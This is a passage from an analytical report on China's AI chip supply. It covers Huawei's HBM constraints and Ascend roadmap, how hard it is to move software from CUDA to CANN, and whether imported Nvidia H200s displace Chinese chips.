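Epoch AI estimated how much of its HBM stockpile Huawei had left at the end of 2025. If Huawei received 80% of the stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, it started with about 166 million gigabytes. The chips it made through the end of 2025 used about 122 million, including the memory lost in the fifth of chips that fail in packaging. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 910Cs after similar losses. Epoch AI added another 150,000 because some of the 2025 chips used smuggled HBM instead of the stockpile.

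The smuggling figure is little better than a guess, because Epoch AI assumed that unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors came from HBM sold to China at $15 a gigabyte. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed but suspected there were others.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. Unless Huawei finds a new foreign source, it will then have to stop making the 910C, which provides almost two-fifths of its computing power for the year. Huawei will have to replace that computing power with chips that use Chinese memory before its total output can grow.

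### What TSMC's suspension changes

Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, a source told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC had been allowed to check a design's computing power and other features and decide for itself whether the chip fell outside the US controls. The November rule ended that option for these customers.

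TSMC then halted their orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they had a US licence. It generally limited them to much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes and to chips without HBM or advanced packaging. It also began checking orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries abroad. Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments too. The US government's list of approved designers includes no company from mainland China.

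Huawei loses little directly, because SMIC already makes its new processors. The other designers will have to adapt their chips to SMIC's process, which usually takes many months, and then compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. AsiaOne reported that SMIC had faced limits on expanding its output. As a result, there will probably be fewer Chinese-designed chips in 2027, though nobody outside the companies knows how many TSMC was making. The chips that remain will depend less on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

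### Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Enflame

Platform companies own or back most of Huawei's main domestic competitors. T-Head belongs to Alibaba, Kunlunxin is Baidu's chip business, and Tencent backs Enflame. Cambricon is independent but has long supplied ByteDance. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head's chips in 2027 and Tencent may spend more on Enflame's, although Huawei will probably remain Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

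Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame have willing customers, but there are few recent figures for how many chips they can make. Most of them need the same scarce supplies as Huawei. If Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026, the remaining quarter is enough for about 70,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. An HBM stack that goes to Cambricon can't go to Huawei, so adding up every company's expansion plans would exaggerate how fast China's total chip production can grow.

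Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei was equipping its own factories, which could eventually free capacity at SMIC for other chip designers such as Cambricon.

Tencent's budget gives an idea of how tight supply is. Half of its 30 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion, would buy about 110,000 950DTs at $20,000 each. That is a third of the number Huawei may make in 2026, and Alibaba and ByteDance want more chips too.

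### How the bottleneck moves by 2028

Epoch AI estimated the output Huawei could sustain without a stockpile or smuggling by assuming it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei would then produce the equivalent of about 120,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, when Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much. In 2028, Huawei would produce close to 1 million, while Nvidia could be making almost 100 million.

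Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power is its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, CXMT should be using more wafers for HBM and wasting fewer of them, which narrows the gap in usable HBM to 11 times. Over the same period, Nvidia moves to a much faster chip, the Rubin Ultra, and its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its total is about 100 times Huawei's.

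Huawei's memory shortage eases a great deal, but its total computing power rises only from 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's, because its weaker processors do less with each gigabyte. Huawei could put more processing into each chip, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and their supply could become the limit. The 2028 figures depend heavily on how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have, which Nvidia hasn't settled. Reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte.

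China's position is better for inference than these figures suggest. Measured by memory bandwidth, the gap narrows from 71 times to 32 times, and Huawei's 2028 output would be equivalent to 2.8 million H100s.

The estimate also leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. The 950PR's memory is probably Chinese, and including the chip raises the estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese memory in 2026 to about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that it would make more chips without HBM. But on 17 September Huawei announced that its next generation would also come in two versions, the 960DT and the 960PR, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the names mean the same as before, Huawei may again use HBM in only one of them.

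### Huawei's next chips

Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. When it first described the 960 in 2025, it promised twice the computing power and bandwidth of the 950, Converge Digest reported. A 960DT that met those specifications would match the H200's computing power and have well over 50% more bandwidth. McGuire had expected Huawei to take until the end of 2027 to pass the H200.

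The H200 matters most for imports because it is the best Nvidia chip that Washington has allowed into China. Huawei is falling behind Nvidia's best chips, and Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

Huawei plans to make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies fail more often, and a packaging fault can ruin everything in the package, including the HBM.

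### Linking weak chips into large systems

Huawei has said it aims to meet demand by building very large linked systems with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips through fast links, whereas Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192.

Converge Digest reported Huawei's claim that the SuperPoD has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin system, then called the NVL144. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, and Huawei needs 114 times as many to get 6.7 times the computing power.

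Chips in Huawei's SuperPoD also can't communicate as freely as those in Nvidia's system, where every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even if they all do so at once. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and connects eight groups. Data going from one group to another has to share links, so the system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic within each group.

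Mixture-of-experts models are fairly well suited to running across many chips. They have many parts but use only a few for each token, so operators can put the parts on different chips and the messages between chips are short. Epoch AI thought Huawei was closest to Nvidia in large systems, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements of its links that outsiders would need to check this.

A system this size uses a lot of electricity, but that may be less of a problem in China than elsewhere. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang as saying in April 2026 that China had fully powered data centres standing empty.

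Customers are buying Huawei's systems. By September 2025, Huawei had installed more than 300 for over 20 customers, according to CGTN (2025). A year later, it had shipped more than 1,000 to over 370 customers, AsiaOne reported. The average fell from about 15 systems per customer to fewer than three, so many of the new buyers may be running trials or fairly small operations. Huawei didn't say how many chips the systems contained.

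Linking chips makes them more useful but doesn't increase their supply. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

### Stacking processors from 2030

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limits by stacking one processor die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This puts more transistors in the same area and shortens some of the connections between them. Huawei is starting with its phone chips in 2026 and reports that stacking raised transistor density by 54% and cut power use by 41%. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030.

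AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. Both dies in a stack have to work. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only 1 to 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies before joining them would avoid much of this loss. AI chips are also harder to cool, because they draw hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Nvidia expects to have stacked chips in 2028, made with a far denser process.

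Huawei's plan also relies on foreign machines to join the dies. Epoch AI found that US export controls don't cover most of this equipment, which comes largely from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. If European governments restricted these machines, Huawei would need Chinese replacements, which are only beginning to appear.

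### When supply could meet Chinese demand

Futurum, a consultancy, gives one of the earliest dates. It forecasts that China's chips and memory will be sufficient by 2028, meaning that further US controls would no longer hold back Chinese AI, and that its software will be sufficient by 2030. It still expects Chinese chips to be worse than Nvidia's.

That is a sensible standard, but the evidence for the date is weak. Futurum points out that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025, to $4.7 billion, but Huawei achieved much of that growth with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Futurum also cites a 20-fold rise in CXMT's revenue, but nearly all of it would have come from ordinary memory. Futurum wrote in May that CXMT was already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200, but six months later Downing found that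 no Chinese company had HBM in volume.

Patel and colleagues make a better case for optimism, because they give wafer numbers for SMIC and separate them from the memory shortage. But they were too pessimistic about memory, predicting that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, partly because Huawei designed the 950PR to do without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading models.

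Judging when supply could be sufficient also requires an estimate of demand. The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that China would add 4.2 million H100e in 2027. Nvidia's sales before the controls suggest a similar figure. According to McGuire, China then provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, and 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100e. Companies might buy more if they could, so 4.2 million a year is a cautious starting estimate of demand.

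Chinese chipmakers would fall well short of demand in 2028, even if it stayed at its 2027 level of 4.2 million H100e. Huawei could make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM. If it also made as many chips without HBM as in 2026, and other Chinese companies provided a fifth of the national total, China would produce about 1.7 million H100e, or 40% of the 4.2 million.

China could make far more AI chips by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Epoch AI stressed that this is only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but it is more than the 8.8 million H100e that the Institute for Progress expected China to have in total in 2027. If Huawei made 80% of the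 Chinese total, the whole industry would make 15 to 22 million a year.

Whether that would be enough depends on how fast demand grows from 4.2 million H100e a year in 2027:

| Yearly growth in demand | Demand in 2030 (H100e) | Share that 15 to 22 million H100e would meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 million | All |
| 50% | 14 million | All |
| 100% | 34 million | 45 to 65% |
| 150% | 66 million | 23 to 33% |

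Even in the optimistic case, Chinese supply catches up by 2030 only if demand grows by no more than about 50 to 75% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has recently grown by about 150% a year. If Chinese demand grew that fast, Chinese companies would still want imports in 2030, however well CXMT and SMIC did. But high prices or slower growth in AI spending could let supply catch up sooner.

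Foreign HBM could speed up the replacement of US chips more than anything else, since SMIC probably has dies to spare. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei could make 11 million H100e in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers that year, but considered that amount implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion. By the same arithmetic, making about 4 million H100e would require smuggling three times the domestic supply, at a cost of around $12 billion. That is still nearly four times as much memory as China stockpiled in 2024. Legal sales could have the same effect if Washington agreed to Beijing's request to relax the HBM controls.

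The date will also differ by type of work. Companies can already move some inference to Huawei's chips, and could move much more once the 950DT and 960DT are available in large numbers. Large training runs will probably be among the last to move, because they need the most arithmetic from each chip and the best links between chips. A company could therefore keep buying Nvidia chips for training for years after it stops needing them for inference.

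## How far Nvidia's software holds its users

A company that gets enough Chinese chips still has to move its programs off Nvidia's CUDA to run them on those chips. The lock-in argument depends mostly on how much that move costs. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it is expensive for a small team but that a large company can afford it. The evidence also suggests that moving is much easier for running finished models than for training new ones.

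### From PyTorch to the chip

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. A line of PyTorch might multiply two tables of numbers without specifying how the chip should do it. PyTorch then calls a kernel, a routine written for that type of chip. For an Nvidia chip, the kernel usually comes from one of CUDA's libraries. For an Ascend chip, a Huawei add-on called torch_npu sends the same operation to a kernel in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, so the developer's line of code can stay the same.

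Other software affects how fast the program runs. A compiler can merge several operations so that the chip accesses memory less often, and a communication library passes results between chips. Engineers also write their own kernels for the slowest parts of a model, such as attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones.

The table lists the main layers. The Ascend column draws mostly on Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

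| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips | What happens in a move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Same file | Same file | They carry over, sometimes in a different number format |
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Most of it carries over |
| Engine for running models | vLLM | vLLM with an Ascend plug-in | It needs new settings and sometimes repairs |
| Training framework | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed | It needs new settings and a lot of testing |
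| Compiler | TorchInductor | CANN's graph compiler | Huawei supplies a replacement |
| Standard kernels | cuBLAS and cuDNN | CANN's operator library | Huawei supplies replacements, with gaps |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL | Huawei supplies a replacement |
| The company's own kernels | Written in CUDA | Written in AscendC | Engineers must rewrite them |

Nvidia's software lead is largest in the lower layers. Nvidia launched CUDA about 12 years before Huawei launched CANN, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). They wrote that developers often found CANN poorly documented and prone to frequent crashes. Just Security attributed much of CUDA's appeal to its large stock of ready-made code.

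After getting a program to run on a new chip, a company still has to tune it, because software has a big effect on speed. Epoch AI cites a test on a single rack of Nvidia chips in which switching from one software engine to another raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip. A company that moves to Ascend and stops tuning too early could lose much of the computing power it paid for.

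### Running a finished model

Yu, a researcher in Shenzhen, moved two demanding programs to a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade other models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts. The other combined the same model with an image reader to answer questions about pictures.

Yu had to make 12 repairs to the Ascend plug-in before both programs worked. Some faults crashed the server only when the first real request arrived, after a start-up that looked normal. Another corrupted the data passing from one group of chips to the next, so the model kept running but gave wrong answers. Yu also switched off several features meant to increase speed because they caused errors.

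The server still crashed occasionally under load when a kernel tried to read a nonexistent memory address. Yu could not trace these faults, so a separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. The grading program handled the most work with about four simultaneous request streams. With six, each ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

Both programs eventually worked, and the picture model's scores matched or beat those from the original software. Yu concluded that engineering cost more than the hardware. That is unsurprising for a single server, and a company with 1,000 servers could spread the cost of the same 12 repairs across all of them. Yu also chose programs that used the least tested parts of Huawei's software, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have been easier to get working.

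Chipmakers can do some of this work before customers need it. Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run DeepSeek's V4 on the day it was released in April 2026, according to TrendForce. It said that only Nvidia had managed this before and that other chipmakers usually took months. Huawei and DeepSeek had worked together before the release, the South China Morning Post reported. But Yu's study appeared in July, so a customer with unusual needs could still face many repairs three months after the launch.

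### Why training is harder to move

Inference only runs a model forwards, from input to answer. Training also runs backwards through the model to work out how each weight contributed to the error, so most operations need a second kernel. The chips must then combine their results and update the weights before the next step. Small numerical errors in a kernel may be invisible in any one step but spoil the model over a run of many weeks.

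Crashes also disrupt training much more than they disrupt serving users. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A server with 16 chips would have a failure about every 114 days, and the operator could send its users to another server in the meantime. A training run on 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and each one could stop the whole run and send it back to its last saved copy. If software faults made failures ten times as common, the server would fail about every 11 days and the training run about every half hour.

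Engineers often judge training software by its model FLOPs utilisation (utilisation for short), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the calculations the model requires. A company that gets 30% utilisation needs a third more chips than one that gets 40% to do the same work in the same time. Utilisation varies a lot from model to model, so it compares two chips fairly only when both train the same model.

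### DeepSeek's attempts on Ascend

The best-known failed attempt to switch from Nvidia is DeepSeek's in 2025. After DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, Chinese regulators encouraged it to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* (The Decoder, citing the Financial Times). Huawei sent engineers to help train the next model, R2, but the team never completed a successful training run on them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia and delayed the model's release (Mishra, 2025, *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*).

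Yet Huawei had already trained a large model on the same line of chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which Huawei published in May, describes a mixture-of-experts model that performed about as well as R1. Huawei used about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% on 4,000 chips before its engineers improved the software. The 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second, enough for 10 trillion in about 79 days.

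So Ascend chips could train a large model when Huawei, which designed the chips and wrote CANN, also designed the model. Huawei had used a simulator to find a design that would run efficiently on Ascend, whereas DeepSeek was presumably trying to train its own design. This suggests that much of DeepSeek's trouble came from moving its work to Ascend, though the reported unstable chips and slow links may also have contributed.

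DeepSeek made more progress with V4. It said in its technical report that it had verified that its method of spreading the model across many chips works on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026). Huawei said that V4-Flash, the smaller version, was partly trained on its chips. But according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. V4 is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek can run its models on Ascend, but weak evidence that it can train them without Nvidia.

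A team in Shenzhen then post-trained the larger version, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adapts a model after its main training run and takes far less computing than that run. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that utilisation was only 11.67% with the published software for Ascend. Communication between chips took up about half of the working time. The attention kernels also slowed the work considerably, because they spent most of their time moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle.

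The team changed how it divided the model among the chips, overlapped more of the work and rewrote the slowest kernels. These changes raised utilisation to 34.22%, so 1,000 chips now do as much as 2,900 would with the original software. Extra engineering is therefore especially valuable to Chinese companies now, when they can't simply buy more chips.

### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Blablová and Rahman found that, of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Many companies used Ascend chips for inference and kept their Nvidia chips for training.

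There is no comparable count for 2025 and 2026, but developers have since trained several much larger models on Chinese chips. By June 2026 a growing number of Chinese AI developers were trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) reported that the food-delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips that month. ByteDance also used Chinese chips to pre-train its Seed-OSS model.

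China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December 2026. 谭 (2026), in *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*, described the chips, framework and whole training process as domestic. The model has 285 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. China Telecom trained it on 8,192 Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, according to Yicai's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The chips were 910Cs, so the cluster had the computing power of about 6,500 H100s.

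| Model | Developer | Work done on Chinese chips | Number of chips | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | Huawei | Training | About 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (June 2026) | Shenzhen team, using DeepSeek's model | Post-training only | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | 34.2% |
| LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | Training | 50,000, make not reported | Not reported |
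| Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) | China Telecom | Training | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Not reported |

There seem to be no reliable public figures for what any of these runs cost. The cost matters because a company can often make a difficult move succeed by using enough engineers' time and wasting enough computing power.

Some of these developers also had little choice. The United States put Huawei and iFlytek on a trade blacklist in 2019, and China Telecom is state-owned. In October 2026 iFlytek released Spark-X2.6, a model with 293 billion weights, and said it had used only domestic computing power (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*). Companies in this position may use Chinese chips even if those chips cost them far more than Nvidia's would.

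Meituan and ByteDance are better evidence against lock-in because they are private companies that compete with other Nvidia customers. Alibaba could become the most informative case. Yicai reported in a headline on 19 November that Alibaba's Qwen team was already training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip unit. That was only two days after Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping, so Alibaba must have started preparing earlier, while it still held a licence to buy H200s.

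Most leading Chinese models probably still needed Nvidia chips for training in mid-2026. Feng (2026) wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

### Huawei's changes to its software and chips

At first, Huawei dealt with CANN's faults by sending engineers to large customers. Blablová and Rahman reported that the engineers helped Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek move their training code from CUDA and keep it running. That can work for a few dozen big customers, but Huawei would need a huge staff to do the same for thousands of small ones.

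Huawei has published the code of many parts of CANN, according to Epoch AI. A customer who finds a faulty kernel in one of those parts can now fix it without waiting for Huawei. Epoch AI also reported that Huawei had set aside tens of thousands of chips for outside developers so that more people could test the software.

Huawei is also making Ascend work with tools that developers already use. Developers who use PyTorch can keep most of their model code. The compiler for Triton, a language for writing kernels, can translate the same kernel for different makes of chip, although the result may need tuning for each. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism for vLLM. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence offers a broader alternative called FlagOS, which supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers,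 정 reported. A company that writes its programs for such tools can switch chips more easily later, whether it is leaving Nvidia or Huawei.

The Ascend 950 addresses a hardware problem that made earlier Ascend chips harder to program than Nvidia's. Suppose a kernel has to add two lists of a million numbers each, pair by pair. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer can write the instructions for adding one pair and tell the chip to run them a million times in parallel. Engineers call this SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which each instruction handles a block of numbers. The programmer had to cut the lists into blocks, move each block into the chip's local memory and move the results out again.

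SIMD works well for large, regular calculations but is awkward when each result depends on data from a different place, as in the attention kernels that slowed down V4-Pro. The 950 also supports SIMT, and Epoch AI pointed out that Huawei gave up some of the chip's area to SIMT support even while making the chip smaller. CUDA kernels should be easier to adapt to the 950, but engineers will still have to translate and tune them. The change does not help with the Ascend 910Cs that companies already own.

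### How users improve the software

New models regularly expose faults in software that previously worked well, even Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that one of Nvidia's engines ran DeepSeek-V4 poorly at first. SemiAnalysis staff fixed a kernel, and Nvidia added the fix to the official code. AMD's software also ran V4 poorly in the first few days, but its engineers made it much faster within a month.

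Each fault a chipmaker fixes makes its chip more attractive to the next customer, who may find more faults. Epoch AI thought a loop like this gave Nvidia much of its software advantage. The most advanced AI companies made heavy demands on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia used what it learned to improve CUDA and its next chips. Chinese developers could help Huawei in the same way, especially since they often publish their models and methods.

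The loop helps whichever supplier has the users, but an extra user usually matters more to the supplier with fewer of them. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 1,000 projects. The chance that at least one developer will run into it is 10% with 100 projects and 67% with 1,100. Going from 10,000 projects to 11,000 makes almost no difference, because someone would nearly always have found the fault already. So 1,000 Chinese projects could improve CANN a great deal, while losing them would do CUDA little harm.

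A developer who can get Nvidia chips has less reason to test Huawei's, which supports part of the case for selling chips to China. But a sale slows the improvement of Huawei's CANN software only if it leaves Huawei with fewer users, which is unlikely while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Supply also limits how quickly a ban on Nvidia's chips could speed up CANN's improvement, because developers can't test Huawei's Ascend chips if they can't buy them.

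### What AI coding agents have achieved

AI agents that write and test code could make leaving CUDA cheaper. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best measurements so far. In the study, agents wrote training software for a particular model and chip, starting from an empty folder. They first had to reproduce the results of existing software bit for bit, and could then change the calculations to make them faster.

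One of the models, MiniCPM5 1B, has about a billion weights, and the researchers tested it on both Nvidia's H100 and an Ascend 910:

| Chip | Utilisation with existing software | Utilisation with the agents' software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% |

The agents cut the gap from 8.3 percentage points to 4.4. Existing software for Ascend probably left more room for improvement, and the agents overtook it within three to five rounds of work, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on the H100.

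In a longer test, the researchers used an earlier version of the agents' software to continue training the model on 32 Ascend chips. The final error was almost the same as with Huawei's MindSpeed (1.3227 and 1.3226). The resulting models averaged 38.2% and 38.9% on eight benchmarks, so the faster software did little or no harm overall. For a smaller model on Ascend, the agent ran on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. Chinese companies may therefore be able to use this method without American AI.

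These results are about tuning, because the agents already had working Ascend software to copy and check against. A company leaving CUDA may have no working Ascend version of its own kernels. The experiments also used at most 32 Ascend chips, far too few to produce many of the failures and communication problems that occur when training on thousands. *SLAI T-Rex* used an agent to speed up some kernels for V4-Pro, on about 1,000 chips, but human engineers did much of the other work. Nobody seems to have published how much time or money agents save in moving a large training system from CUDA to CANN.

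### The cost of leaving

The earlier calculation of lock-in compared the savings from Chinese chips with a one-off cost S of leaving Nvidia. Yu's experience suggests adding a yearly cost M, because each new version of Huawei's software may need fresh repairs and tests. A company then gains by leaving within T years if

((u − c) × Q − M) × T > S.

The company that spends $1 billion a year on US chips could save 10% with Chinese ones, at a one-off cost of $250 million. If it also needs 100 extra engineers at $200,000 a year each, M is $20 million a year. Its net saving falls from $100 million a year to $80 million, and the move pays for itself in just over three years instead of two and a half. A company that spends only $100 million a year would save $10 million on chips, but if it had to do all the work itself, it would pay $20 million for the engineers and never gain by leaving.

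The price of Chinese chips, c, must also allow for their lower utilisation. In He and colleagues' test with existing software, a company would need about 21% more peak computing power on Ascend than on the H100 to do the same work, which would cancel a 10% discount. With the agents' software, it would need about 9% more, which the discount would roughly offset.

CUDA's hold is therefore strongest on small companies with their own kernels and training systems. A small company that only runs popular models can avoid most of the work of moving them to Chinese chips by renting from a cloud provider that has already done it. For the platform companies, the chip shortage is probably a bigger obstacle than the software. Chi and Xu reported that even MiniMax, a much smaller developer, named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on its latest model, M4.

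As companies build more software for Ascend, leaving Huawei will become harder too. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a model that Huawei designed to spread work evenly across its Ascend chips, with kernels written to run it faster. A company that follows this approach would have to rewrite those kernels, and perhaps change its model, to get the best performance from Nvidia's chips again.

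## Whether imported chips displace Chinese chips or add to them

Supporters of the H200 sales hope that American chips will replace Huawei's in Chinese data centres. Whether they do depends on how far Chinese demand exceeds supply.

### A simple model

Let D be the computing power that Chinese companies want to buy in a year at current prices, K the amount that Chinese chipmakers can supply, and M the amount that companies import. Suppose buyers always take the American chip first, which is the worst case for Huawei. The Chinese supply left unsold is then

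K + M − D,

or zero if that is negative, and it can't exceed K.

If Chinese buyers want more computing power than Chinese chipmakers and imports can supply together, one more imported chip adds to China's total and takes no sales from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. If buyers want less than that, one more import leaves an equal amount of Chinese computing power unsold, and China's total stays the same. Chinese chipmakers can't lose more sales than they have chips to sell, so if buyers want all the imports, China's total rises by at least the computing power imported minus what Chinese chipmakers can supply.

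Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e. If other Chinese companies provide a fifth of the national total, that total, K, is about 1.1 million. As for M, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters story based on five unnamed people, reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the orders were about 2.3 times Huawei's estimated output.

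| Demand D (H100e) | Chinese supply unsold if 2 million H200s arrive | Chinese supply unsold if 100,000 arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 million | None | None |
| 3.0 million | 0.1 million | None |
| 2.4 million | 0.7 million | None |
| 2.0 million | 1.1 million (all of it) | None |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) expected China to add 4.2 million H100e of capacity in 2027, including 1.8 million rented abroad. Companies that could import H200s freely would probably rent less, so the relevant figure lies between 2.4 million, which excludes the added rentals, and 4.2 million. It could be higher if companies wanted more capacity than IFP expected them to get. Full delivery of the orders might therefore have displaced no Chinese chips, or it might have left nearly two-thirds of Chinese supply unsold.

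Limited budgets could also have forced Chinese companies to choose between suppliers. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, 2 million H200s would cost $54 billion. That is almost 40% of what Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to spend in 2026, including on buildings and power. But ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed the H200, compared with roughly 85 billion in 2025, so most of its H200 money would have come from a budget that already went to Nvidia. Companies may also have ordered more H200s than they needed, as buyers often do when they expect rationing.

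### Orders, approvals and deliveries

Nvidia delivered only a small part of what Chinese companies ordered. Its first H200 sales to China, in the quarter to 26 July 2026, made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). Its licensed sales in the next quarter were $2.4 billion. At $27,000 a chip, Nvidia sold at most about 33,000 H200s in the first of these quarters and 89,000 in the second. The 89,000 would equal a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

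| Stage | H200s | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders for 2026 | More than 2 million | 2.3 times |
| US approvals over six months, if all were for H200s | Nearly 900,000 | About the same |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | 68% |
| Possible Chinese approvals, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 | Less than 23% |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, late April to October | At most about 122,000 | 14% |
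| In mainland China by 11 November (Grunewald's estimate) | About 40,000 | 5% |

The Hong Kong figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16 billion, about five times the licensed sales Nvidia reported, so either the figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sold. Nvidia had about 600,000 standalone H200s in stock in December 2025, so it may have moved unsold stock to Hong Kong, but that is a guess.

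Few of those chips can have been in use. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), so running 600,000 chips would take up to about 765 megawatts. A chip in storage adds no computing power, and it displaces a Chinese chip only if its owner has already spent money that could have bought one or has stopped looking for an alternative.

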